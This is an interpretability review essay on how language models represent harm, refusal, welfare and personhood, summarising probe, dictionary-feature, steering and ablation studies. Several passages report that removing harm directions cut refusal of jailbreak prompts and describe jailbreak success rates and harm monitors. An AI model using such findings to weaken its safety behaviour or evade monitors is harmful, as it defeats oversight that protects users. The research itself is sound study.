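*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions varied between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent. The researchers suggest that this could help explain why fine-tuning a model to accept unsafe requests in one area sometimes weakens its safety behaviour in many others. If so, a model's caution could generalise well across kinds of harm because they trigger a shared refusal mechanism, rather than because the model has a single concept of harm.

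Later work raises doubts about how to interpret such harm directions. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at the end of the instruction in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the instruction's last token explained the scores. After the researchers corrected for that token, scores from models trained by the same recipe still correlated at 0.74, so some signal remained.

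Zhao and colleagues also built a detector from the harmfulness signal. It was right on 75% of requests that used persuasion to get past the safety training of Qwen2, an open model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained for this job. But a detector can catch more harmful requests by raising more false alarms. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared detectors of this kind with the models' own refusals in 15 models, at equal false-alarm rates, and the detectors did no better. This makes it less clear that models routinely represent more about harm than they act on.

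### Fifty-five probes that point the same way

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 categories of harm, including employment scams, racial hate and weapons, to find out how far different harms share a direction. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and read the output of its attention blocks, the parts of the model that move information between tokens. Each probe learned to separate ten harmful prompts in its category from ten harmless ones. The harmless prompts were the same for every category and came from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions.

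Accuracy on held-out data averaged 0.90. The researchers then put the 55 probe directions for each layer into one matrix and applied singular value decomposition. This method finds perpendicular components in order of how much of the vectors' total squared length, or energy, each one accounts for. If $\sigma_i$ is the size of the *i*-th component, the effective rank is the smallest number of components that reach a chosen share τ of the energy:

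$$K = \min\left\{m : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{55}\sigma_i^2} \geq \tau\right\}$$

In every layer except the second-to-last, one component accounted for nearly all the variation in the 55 probes (an effective rank of 1 with τ at 95%).

Shah and colleagues also steered the model along this component. Llama Guard 3 rated 89% of the model's responses to 100 harmful prompts as safe without steering, and 100% with the best steering. Steering also cut the success rate of AutoDAN, a method that writes jailbreaks automatically, from 94% to 50%. Ablating the main component raised the share of safe responses only to 91%, and ablating all 55 directions gave the same result.

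These results show that the component affects behaviour, but not whether it represents harm or refusal. A refusal counts as a safe response, and Zhao and colleagues found that pushing a model *towards* harmfulness makes it refuse. The sign of a component from singular value decomposition is also arbitrary, so subtracting it could move the activations in either direction. The inversion test with the cake and the bomb would help determine which of the two the component represents.

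### What an effective rank of 1 leaves room for

An effective rank of 1 sounds as if the 55 categories were a single thing. In the model with a shared part *s* and private parts $e_k$, however, every category can have its own perpendicular part and the rank will still be 1. Let the squared lengths be $|s|^2 = 20$ and $|e|^2 = 1$. The dot product of each vector with itself is 21, and with any other it is 20. The matrix of these products has one large eigenvalue, $55|s|^2 + |e|^2$, and 54 small ones, each equal to $|e|^2$. The first component's share of the energy is therefore

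$$\frac{55 \times 20 + 1}{55 \times (20 + 1)} = \frac{1101}{1155} \approx 0.95$$

This meets the 95% threshold, although there are 54 further components and every private part is nonzero. The result does limit the size of the private parts, because 55 vectors of this form have rank 1 at 95% only if $|s|^2$ is at least about 18.6 times $|e|^2$.

Private parts that small can still carry a lot of information. The difference between two categories, such as fraud and violence, is

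$$v_j - v_k = e_j - e_k$$

The shared part cancels, and the remaining distance is √2, or about 1.4. If the activations within each category vary by a standard deviation of 0.2 along this line, the two categories are seven standard deviations apart, and a probe could separate them almost perfectly. The share of energy describes how similar the categories look compared with harmless prompts, but it doesn't determine how well the model distinguishes them or whether it treats them differently.

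Suppose instead that the average activations for the 55 categories are $e_k$, with no common part, and the average for the harmless prompts is $m$, perpendicular to all of them. Each probe points roughly along $e_k - m$, the difference between its category's average and the harmless average. All 55 probes therefore share the part $-m$, and if $|m|^2$ is 20, the calculation again gives 95%. Using the same harmless prompts for every category is enough to produce the result.

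### Shared directions in an untrained model

*Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* (2026) provides direct evidence that this kind of comparison can mislead. Maruyama and Pace followed seven categories of harm through 39 stages in the training of Olmo 3 7B, whose developers published its intermediate versions. They used 1,000 prompts for each category, far more than Shah and colleagues, but also took all their harmless prompts from Alpaca. They scored each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

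The AUROC was already very high at the start of training, when the model's weights were random and it had learned nothing about harm. The directions for some categories were also already closer to each other than to the rest. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary, the early scores for some categories fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, but the scores for violence and privacy violations stayed near the maximum. The untrained model's scores fell close to chance only on a test set that replaced the harmful content of each prompt and kept its structure.

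The trained model's harm categories shared a component but remained distinct. Drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence formed a fairly tight group. Discrimination and hate speech lay further out, and privacy violations were furthest from the rest. Most of this arrangement formed early in training and stayed stable, although privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to general harm when instruction tuning began. This looks like a concept with a moderate shared component, but some of the pattern may come from the wording of the prompts.

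The evidence from *Death by a Thousand Directions* has similar problems. There were only ten prompts per category, so holding out a tenth for testing leaves one prompt. If the split was by token instead, words from the same prompt could appear in both training and testing. The probes were also tried on new data, with harmful requests from another collection and school maths problems as the harmless examples. Their average accuracy fell to 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5, even though maths problems should be among the easiest texts to tell from requests for help with a crime.

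Shah and colleagues also listed the highest-scoring words for several probes. The weapons and data theft probes came from different layers, but nine of their top ten words were the same, including "Talal", "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the". Those words suggest news reports more than danger. The two probes could share a component that explains the overlap without representing any harm common to weapons and data theft.

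The researchers then removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a second probe on what remained. The second probes were also highly accurate, so one direction per category didn't contain all the usable information. Shah and colleagues thought that each category might have a more complicated representation. A simpler possibility is that the first probes were slightly off. If a probe's direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the true difference between harmful and harmless prompts, removing it leaves a fraction

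$$\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.44$$

of that difference in place, and a second probe could use it. The second set of probes also had a large common component, reaching rank 1 in every layer once the threshold was down to 84%. With so few prompts, neither explanation is easy to rule out.

### Self-harm in four models

Posts about self-harm bear more directly on welfare than requests for help with a crime, because the writer may be the one in danger. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, compared four small open models on two sets of social media posts. For each model, they trained a probe and also calculated the direction from the average control post to the average self-harm post. They measured separation along that direction with Cohen's *d*, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

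The table shows the results for the cleaner collection. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a separation of *d* corresponds to an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column uses this formula to put the single direction on the same scale as the probe.

| Model | AUROC of the probe | Cohen's *d* of the average direction | Implied AUROC |
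|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.92 | 2.03 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.95 | 2.06 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.97 | 2.08 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.97 | 1.18 | 0.80 |

The direction between the averages does nearly as well as the probe in three models but much worse in Gemma. The same gap appears on the other collection. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros conclude that Gemma's signal for self-harm is spread across the activation space rather than concentrated in one direction.

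That conclusion needs a qualification, because a linear probe also scores every post along a single direction. The direction between two groups' averages can separate the groups poorly if posts vary a lot along it for other reasons. Suppose self-harm posts differ from the controls by 1 on average along each of two perpendicular axes. Within each group, the standard deviation is 3 along the first axis, perhaps because posts differ in length, and 0.5 along the second. The direction between the averages then has a *d* of 0.66, while the second axis alone has a *d* of 2. Gemma may therefore have a good direction for self-harm that averaging doesn't find, so a low score for an averaged direction is weak evidence that the concept is scattered.

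The direction also changed with depth. The average cosine between directions from neighbouring layers was 0.76 to 0.92, but cosines between directions from the first and last thirds of a model were 0.14 to 0.38. A researcher who compared grief at layer 5 with shame at layer 25 could mistake this rotation for a difference between the two feelings.

The probes' errors suggest that they tracked the vocabulary of self-harm more closely than the writer's distress. They often missed posts that expressed self-harm through metaphor or pop culture. Many of their false alarms were mental health campaigns and descriptions of someone else's crisis, which use the same vocabulary. A probe for welfare would need to classify both kinds of case correctly.

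### Different harms at different depths

Different harms may share a direction but appear in the model's representation at different layers. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, learned one general harm direction for each layer and tracked each prompt's score along these directions. They recorded the first layer where the score passed a threshold and the share of layer-to-layer steps on which it rose, which would be about half if the score moved at random.

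| Category, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average first layer, out of 32 | Share of steps that rise |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7.4 | 0.83 |
| Violence and physical harm | 9.1 | 0.81 |
| Hate speech | 10.8 | 0.75 |
| Cyberattacks | 11.3 | 0.77 |
| Sexual content | 12.7 | 0.72 |
| Direct harmful requests | 14.2 | 0.79 |
| Social stereotypes | 19.4 | 0.58 |
| Harmless prompts | — | 0.49 |

Violence passed the threshold about ten layers before stereotypes did, and the order was similar in a second model, OLMo2-7B. Mohammad and Bayazıt conclude that one direction per layer is not enough for diffuse harms that depend on culture, and they recommend using several.

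The order could have other explanations. The researchers learned each direction from all kinds of harm together, so it may fit the most common kinds best. Stereotypes might have their own clear direction at layer 9 that the general one misses. Jailbreaks passed the threshold well before plain harmful requests, although disguised intent should take longer to recognise if the score measures harm. The early layers may be responding to the unusual style of jailbreaks instead. With Llama, even random directions detected harmful prompts with an F1 score of 77 out of 100, against 86 for the learned ones, so harmful and harmless prompts in these collections seem to differ in many ways.

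Ablation gives better evidence that the direction matters. The researchers took 200 jailbreak prompts that Llama usually refused and removed the direction at the layer where the score rose fastest. The refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 61%. Removing the direction at layer 4 or layer 30 lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. As in the other steering studies, though, the measured outcome was refusal. The experiment therefore links the general harm direction to cautious behavior but doesn't show what role, if any, it plays in how the model represents an injured or insulted person.

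### Dictionary features for harmful intent

None of these studies used a dictionary. In the clearest comparison of dictionary features with ordinary probes, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. The disappointing results contributed to the team's move away from SAE research.

To make the task hard, the researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and put harmful text in some harmless ones, which only asked the model to count the words in that text or convert it to capitals. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 1,014 similar ones. They then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data.

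An ordinary probe on the raw activations was almost perfect everywhere. The researchers also trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations to see how much relevant information the reconstruction had lost.

| | Training data | Similar data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a probe on the raw activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss with the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
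| Loss with an SAE fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is about 25 times larger on new data than on familiar data, where it is negligible. A researcher who tested only on familiar data would have concluded that the dictionary kept everything relevant.

Probes that used a few dictionary features did worse than the ordinary probe. The best single feature couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also worked on similar requests, but it did noticeably worse on new kinds of requests. Fine-tuning the SAE on conversations closed only about half the gap. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) made a broader comparison and likewise found that SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets but had no consistent advantage over ordinary methods.

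A single direction detects harmful intent even under disguises absent from the probe's training data, although the dictionary features alone make harmful intent look scattered. One would expect this if the dictionary had missed a common direction. Smith and colleagues are more cautious, suggesting that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, that the dictionary might have learned those concepts badly or missed some of them, or that it might represent misleading patterns just as well as the real signal. They guess that several of these explanations are true. They also note that if harmful intent were a vague, subjective concept, it would be surprising that the ordinary probe generalised so well.

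The new data used different jailbreaks and requests from a different source, but the researchers didn't leave an entire category of harm out of the probe's training data. The probe's success therefore shows that it transfers from one jailbreak to another, but not whether it would transfer from violence to fraud.

The dictionary helped find flaws in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to detect question marks. The harmless prompts, which came from Alpaca, included questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before training their final probes. The harmless prompts for the 55 categories and for the Olmo study also came from Alpaca, so a shared component in those studies could include similar differences.

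### Features for care

The moral psychology concept of care is closer to concern for people. According to Moral Foundations Theory, human morality rests on several distinct concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A rival theory holds that all moral judgements depend on perceived harm. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the separate concerns in 14 open models. For each concern, they averaged a model's activations over about 200 one-sentence scenarios, such as scenes of cruelty for care, and subtracted its average activations for breaches of ordinary social convention.

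They found a separate direction for each foundation and argue that this supports the theory that morality involves several concerns, rather than harm alone. But the separation is modest. On Reddit posts, the median AUROC across the seven models without instruction training was 0.61 for authority, the easiest foundation to detect, and 0.56 for loyalty. Loyalty and authority were close to each other in all 14 models, and fairness was usually closer to authority than to care. The directions seem to capture more than a single scale of harm, but they don't closely match the five foundations.

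The researchers then searched public SAEs for features with directions close to each foundation's. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features for care fell into two groups, one for physical suffering and one for emotional distress. This result is closer than any other dictionary result to the worry about forty kinds of suffering, but an ordinary split in the dictionary could produce the same two groups.

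Steering doesn't settle it either. Yu and colleagues added up the directions of the ten closest features for each foundation and steered with the sum. This changed the models' answers to a questionnaire about moral values, usually by more than the foundation's own direction did. But the researchers had chosen the ten features for their similarity to that direction, and adding them up strengthens whatever they share with it. If ten features each have a cosine of 0.2 with the care direction and are otherwise perpendicular, the cosine of their sum with it is

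$$\frac{10 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{10^2 \times 0.2^2 + 10 \times (1 - 0.2^2)}} \approx 0.54$$

The sum could therefore work well even if each feature alone did little. A more informative experiment would steer with only the features for physical suffering and measure how the model responds to someone who is lonely or humiliated. If these features changed the response in the same way as the features for emotional distress, the two groups would have a common causal role.

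### Tests of welfare itself

Few studies look directly at how models represent whether things go well or badly for someone. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) examined how Gemma 2 9B represents pain and pleasure in prompts that require a decision. A probe at the last token separated pain from pleasure perfectly (AUROC 1.00) from the first or second layer onwards. A classifier that used only word counts reached about 0.74, so the probe used more than word choice. But the model has done very little processing by those layers, and attention can copy information about an earlier word such as "pain" to the end of the prompt almost immediately. We would expect a label for the words *pain* and *pleasure* to produce perfect separation this early, so the result is weak evidence that the model represents how someone fares.

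One set of scenarios in the ETHICS benchmark comes closer to welfare. It contains pairs of short first-person stories, one more pleasant for the narrator than the other. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) extracted a "utility" direction from 20, 50 or 100 of these pairs in two Llama 2 models. It compared extraction methods by the cosines between the directions they produced. Two methods can produce similar directions because both pick up the same pleasant vocabulary. A transfer test would have to extract the direction from stories about some kinds of benefit, such as friendship and health, and test it on stories about others, such as money.

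Research on what models prefer uses "utility" in another sense, to mean how highly the model itself ranks an outcome. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between outcomes and trained probes to predict each model's rankings. The probes were more accurate for larger models. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a direction that predicts which tasks a model will choose, and steering along it changes those choices. These representations of value have a causal role, but they don't necessarily represent welfare. A model could rank an outcome highly even though it is bad for everyone involved, or correctly represent an outcome as good for someone and have no preference about it.

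None of these studies combined varied kinds of welfare, matched wording and a test of causal role. The materials would not be hard to write. In one pair of stories, a widow might get a letter saying that her pension will continue, or that it will stop. In a control pair, the letter would say the same about a magazine she never reads, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "stop". Other pairs could cover injury, friendship, humiliation and unexpected good luck. Some should include losses that the person hasn't discovered, to separate welfare from feelings, and some should have no wrongdoer, to separate welfare from harmful intent.

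For the transfer test, a researcher would leave out each of these kinds of harm in turn. If the probe transferred, the researcher would then ablate its direction while the model advised the widow. A general loss of fluency would show little. The direction would be a good candidate for a unified concept of welfare if the model could still explain pension rules but no longer treated the lost income as a problem for her, and if the ablation had the same kind of effect when the model advised people who had been injured or humiliated.

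## People

A model that represents a widow's loss of her pension as harmful still has to represent whose loss it is. The model has never read about her, and the text may not give her name. A concept of a person would have to cover her as well as named individuals such as Margaret Thatcher, roles such as "nurse", groups such as "tenants", fictional characters, and the user, who may appear only as "I".

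Recognising a person is also different from representing someone as a being whose interests count, which philosophers call a moral patient. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes moral patients, who have rights because harm to them matters, from moral agents, who have responsibilities. Psychologists find a similar division in how people perceive minds. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) separates perceived agency, which covers abilities such as planning and self-control, from perceived experience, which covers sensing and feeling and is the basis for moral consideration.

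| Case | A person? | Do its own interests count? |
|---|---|---|
| A politician in the news | Yes | Yes |
| An unnamed stranger | Yes | Yes |
| The user | Yes | Yes |
| A murder victim in a novel | Within the story | Only within the story |
| An injured dog | No | Yes |
| A company that fears a lawsuit | Only in law | No, though its staff's and owners' do |
| A statue of the politician | No | No |
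| A household robot | No | Disputed |

A direction that separates the first three cases from the statue could represent the property in either column. The dog and novel cases help distinguish the two.

### Features for famous people

In 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported features in Claude 3 Sonnet for Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin. The features fired on descriptions of these people and on relevant history. The Franklin feature, for example, fired in passages about her X-ray work.

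To check which concepts had features, the researchers gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. A person then judged whether the automatic description of any of these features singled out the concept. A feature described as responding to mid-century physicists "such as" Feynman didn't count, but one described as responding to such physicists, "especially" Feynman, barely did. Whether a feature counted as representing an individual or a kind of person therefore depended partly on the wording of its description.

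The researchers measured coverage in detail for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of features that ever fired. The largest dictionary had about 12 million such features, so its threshold was roughly one appearance in 12 million tokens. If the same rule holds for people, someone mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion such features, and most people are probably mentioned less often than that. A feature for Thatcher and none for the widow would reflect how often people write about each of them, not a difference in how the model represents people.

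### Features for known and unknown entities

Some features cover famous and obscure names much more broadly. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each dictionary feature *j* and type of entity *t*, they computed the share of known entities on which the feature fired, minus the share of unknown ones. They then looked for the feature with the best score on its worst type:

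$$\max_j \min_t \left(f^{\,known}_{j,t} - f^{\,unknown}_{j,t}\right)$$

The best feature for known entities fired on "LeBron James", "San Francisco" and "12 Angry Men". The best feature for unknown entities fired on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on "20 Angry Men". Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller chat model refuse almost all questions, even one about a well-known player. This steering was strong, with the added vector about twice as long as a typical activation vector. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer.

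These features track whether the model can recall facts about something. They group LeBron James with San Francisco and separate him from Wilson Brown, whereas a concept of a person would group the two players and exclude the city. The result still shows that a single dictionary feature can cover very different kinds of thing, so SAEs don't always split up a broad distinction.

### What the Einstein feature contains

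Leask and colleagues used their meta-SAE to decompose the Einstein feature into six parts: science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

The meta-SAE has far fewer parts than directions to rebuild, so it has to reuse them. Suppose it uses the "famous people" part, $m_{famous}$, for both Einstein and Thatcher:

$$d_{Einstein} \approx a_1 m_{famous} + a_2 m_{science} + \dots$$

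$$d_{Thatcher} \approx b_1 m_{famous} + b_2 m_{politics} + \dots$$

The two features may never fire on the same token, but a later layer that reads along $m_{famous}$ would respond to both. A very specific feature can therefore still contain a shared component, as the feature for "short" contained the component for the letter S.

Comparing the two features directly might not reveal that component. The meta-SAE explained 55% of variance on average. If the six parts of the Einstein direction were perpendicular, equal in size and together made up that share of its squared length, its cosine with each part would be about 0.30. Another direction with the same proportions that shared only one of these parts would have a cosine of 0.09 with the Einstein direction. Random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have cosines around 0.04, so the overlap would be easy to miss.

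However, the "famous people" part leaves out nearly everyone, and it may have more to do with biographies and news reports than with human beings. No part on the list is simply "person", but this is weak evidence that GPT-2 lacks such a component, because every famous person is a person and the meta-SAE may have absorbed the broader concept into the narrower part. A researcher could check by finding a "person" direction with a probe and measuring how much of it the "famous people" part contains. A component that many people's features share also need not be about people, since Einstein shares the capital E part with Ethiopia.

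### Animate and inanimate

Animacy, meaning whether something is alive, sentient or able to act on purpose, is a broader concept than personhood, and researchers have studied it more. *When Language Models Fall in Love* (2023) tested whether models prefer sentences that put animate nouns where the grammar normally requires them. On active sentences with an object, models did so over 80% of the time, and some did better than people. On passive sentences, models reached 80% and people 86%.

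A model can pass such tests by learning that "waitress" is an animate word and "picture" is not. A harder test uses something that only the story makes animate, such as a teapot that complains of loneliness. *Animate, or Inanimate, That is the Question for Large Language Models* (2024), which looked only at behaviour, found that models' responses to such cases resembled people's. The first mention was surprising, and later ones were much less so.

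Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the circuit behind this ability, meaning the set of connections inside the model that produces it. They used pairs such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing. Their measure, *m*, was the model's average logit for several hundred person nouns minus its average for a similar number of other nouns. They ran the model on the second sentence while copying the circuit's signals from the first, and calculated how much of the preference for a person this restored:

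$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{patched} - m_{second}}{m_{first} - m_{second}}$$

In Qwen 3 4B, 1.74% of the connections were enough to restore 85% of the preference. In three other models, it took 7 to 13%. Ablating the top 20 connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four models.

The researchers then changed the sentences, the possible answers (from nouns like "farmer" to names), or both. The table shows how often the original circuit still gave the right kind of answer.

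| Model | New sentences | Names as answers | Both changed | Whole model, both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 95% | 69% | 5% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 83% | 47% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% | 89% | 17% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% | 79% | 52% | 94% |

The second column of results is the most relevant to people, because the circuits partly transferred from roles to names. Punzo and colleagues conclude from the failures in the next column that each circuit captures only part of how the model handles animacy.

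Those failures may look worse than they are. Suppose *m* is 0.1 for the first sentence and −2 for the second. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.86 would raise *m* from −2 to −0.19, which still counts as wrong even though the circuit restored most of the difference. The paper reports faithfulness of 0.86 to 0.92 with both changes, but it gives the same values for new sentences alone, so one set may be a copying error.

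Even if a circuit fails to transfer, the representation may not be scattered, since different connections could write to the same direction. The study contrasts people with things like storms, so it doesn't test how the models represent dogs, companies or robots.

### Who has a mind

In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to rate, from 0 to 10, how far a wider range of things have minds. They also found a direction that makes a model more likely to agree that it is conscious, and added it to the models' activations.

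| Kind of being | Average of 500 people | Models, unsteered | Models, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | — | 7.00 | 7.11 |
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 7.54 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 6.95 |
| Other natural things | 2.36 | 2.26 | 6.99 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 6.82 |
| The model itself | — | 2.17 | 7.04 |

Steering along one direction raised the ratings of every kind except humans, which suggests a common component for having a mind. But all the steered ratings lie between 6.8 and 7.6, so the steering might instead push the models towards answering "about 7" to any question. Asking the steered models whether a mountain is durable or edible would help distinguish these explanations. Kim and colleagues did use questions about physical properties as a control in a related analysis of how training changes the angles between directions. Their steering did not change the models' ability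 to work out what characters believe, so that ability seems at least partly separate from the willingness to say that something has a mind.

*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models attributed sentience to humans more confidently, while larger Qwen models more confidently denied that language models, including themselves, were sentient.

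Saying that something has a mind is different from giving its interests weight. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) examined how much weight models give animals' interests, using their behaviour as evidence. Models tended to value animals less than humans, particularly farmed animals. They often accepted or elaborated on statements about pigs, cows and chickens, but almost always refused to do so for cats, dogs and dolphins. The study tentatively suggests that models give more weight to cognitive capacity than to species as such. That could reflect a general rule about whose interests count, but the difference between pigs and dogs looks more like a pattern learned from human attitudes or refusal training. Behaviour alone can't show which representations produced these responses.

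### Attaching traits to the right person

The widow has no feature of her own, so the model has to build a representation of her from the text and keep her circumstances separate from her neighbour's. Researchers call this binding. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposed that a model gives each entity and its attributes a matching internal tag, or binding ID, and answers questions about an entity by looking for the attribute with the same tag. When the researchers swapped the positions of two attributes' activations, the model still matched each attribute to the right entity.

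Later studies found related mechanisms. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) found that tags based on order of appearance link characters, objects and states, which lets a model work out what each character believes. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks and found that position becomes unreliable in the middle of a long context, where models rely more on other signals.

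In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied what happens when a model reads about one character after another. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight entities with four sentences per entity, which implied a trait such as patience or bravery without naming it. Probes on Qwen3-32B at the full stops could identify the current character's trait almost perfectly, and usually the previous character's as well. The two sets of probe directions were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. The traits were also arranged differently in each set, whereas the emotion vectors for present and other speakers had much the same internal geometry.

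In a list where Alice comes just before Bob, the researchers copied in activations from a version in which Alice had a different trait. This changed the model's answer about whether anyone in the list had that trait when they copied the activations at Alice's words, but had almost no effect at Bob's words, even though a probe could read Alice's trait there too. The information at Bob's words did affect the answer when the question was who came after Alice. So even when a probe can read from some point in the text that a person is hurt, the model may not use the information there to answer a direct question about that person.

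The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant described themselves, and information about them had no special status. This is some evidence that the model uses a shared mechanism for the user and invented characters. But models also bind colours to squares and circles, so the mechanism may be for things in general rather than for people.

Binding can also fail. Given sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", Qwen3-32B barely did better than chance when asked who did what, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded. A model that made this kind of mistake could protect the wrong person even if it had an excellent concept of harm. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a method that could help detect such errors. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third determines which name goes with which country.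 A researcher who replaced the country probe with an injury probe could see whom the model represents as hurt.

### Testing the kinds left out

No published study seems to have run the most direct test of whether a model has a unified concept of a person. Researchers would train a probe on some kinds of people, such as named individuals and roles, and test it on the kinds left out, such as strangers, groups, fictional characters and the user. They would repeat this, leaving out each kind in turn. The test would also include near misses such as statues, companies, robots, and ships called "she".

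The test needs near misses because a probe could learn something simpler than personhood. A probe for "something that acts" would fire on every person who does something, but also on a company that sues and a robot that opens a door. If half the test cases were people and half were such near misses, this probe would have 100% recall but 50% precision, for an F1 score of 0.67. A probe for fame would instead lose recall by missing the strangers.

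The wording needs just as much care, because a probe can succeed on vocabulary alone, as *World Properties without World Models* showed for emotions. One solution is to use the same words in both versions:

- The deckhand was called Lincoln and the boat was called Mercy. Nobody went back for Lincoln.
- The deckhand was called Mercy and the boat was called Lincoln. Nobody went back for Lincoln.

A probe at the final "Lincoln" can separate these only if the model has bound the name to the right thing. Researchers should also vary the prompt format. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how Mistral-7B represents demographic groups, uses four kinds of prompt for each group, including first-person statements and structured profiles. It treats disagreement between the prompt types as a sign that a result is fragile.

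If the probe transferred, a researcher could next try steering the model by adding the probe's direction at the word "statue" in "The lorry hit the statue" and asking what to do next. If the direction represents a person, the model might suggest calling an ambulance instead of a stonemason. The researcher could also remove the direction at the word "cyclist" in a similar sentence, using random directions of the same length as a control. If the model then failed to identify the cyclist as human, the direction would be involved in recognising people. If it still identified the cyclist as human but treated the collision only as damage to a bicycle, the direction would be a better candidate for representing someone whose interests count. The researcher could then repeat the experiment with a child, a crowd and the user to see whether the same direction mattered for all of them.

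## What scattered concepts would mean for an AI's concern for people

Even if the tests on the cyclist, the child and the crowd found no common direction, that would not by itself show that an AI built on the model could care only about fragments of people's welfare. Concern here means a learned tendency to act in someone's interest, whether or not the model feels anything. Developers mostly try to instil this tendency late in training by rewarding good behaviour on examples, so how broad that concern is depends heavily on which of the model's representations the tendency becomes linked to.

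A developer might train a model to protect people from injury, fraud and harassment, but no set of training examples can cover every way a life can go badly. If the model represents all harms with a common component, training can attach the protective behaviour to that component, and harms missing from the examples will trigger it too. Without a common component, training may attach the behaviour to injury, fraud and harassment separately, and the model might then do nothing to help a tenant whose landlord has turned off her heating.

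Even with a unified concept, the model might not learn the broader lesson, because most examples fit more than one rule. A transcript in which an assistant refuses to reveal a patient's diagnosis fits both "protect people" and "never discuss diagnoses". Researchers at Anthropic suspect this ambiguity is one reason training on demonstrations can fail to generalise, especially when the intended rule is a complex principle. As a remedy, they propose model spec midtraining, which trains the model on documents explaining the developer's principles and the reasons for them before training it on demonstrations.

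### Twenty kinds of harm, twelve of them in training

A small calculation shows how scattered a concept must be before concern stops spreading. Suppose there are 20 kinds of harm to people, and the training examples cover 12 of them. As in the earlier model, kind *k* has the vector $v_k = s + e_k$, where $s$ is shared by all kinds and $e_k$ is specific to kind *k*. If each vector has length 1, the cosine *c* between any two kinds equals $|s|^2$.

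Let the model's concern be a single vector *w*, whose dot product with the activations sets how strongly the model protects the person, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Training has to bring this product to 1 for the 12 kinds in the examples. Many vectors would do that. Training in small steps from $w = 0$ finds the shortest one, which is the same multiple of every training vector:

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + 11c} \sum_{k=1}^{12} v_k$$

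A kind of harm that was not in the examples has a dot product of *c* with each of the 12 training vectors, so the model's concern for it is

$$\frac{12c}{1 + 11c}$$

| Cosine between kinds | Concern for the 12 trained kinds | Concern for the other 8 | Concern for the other 19 if training covers only one kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

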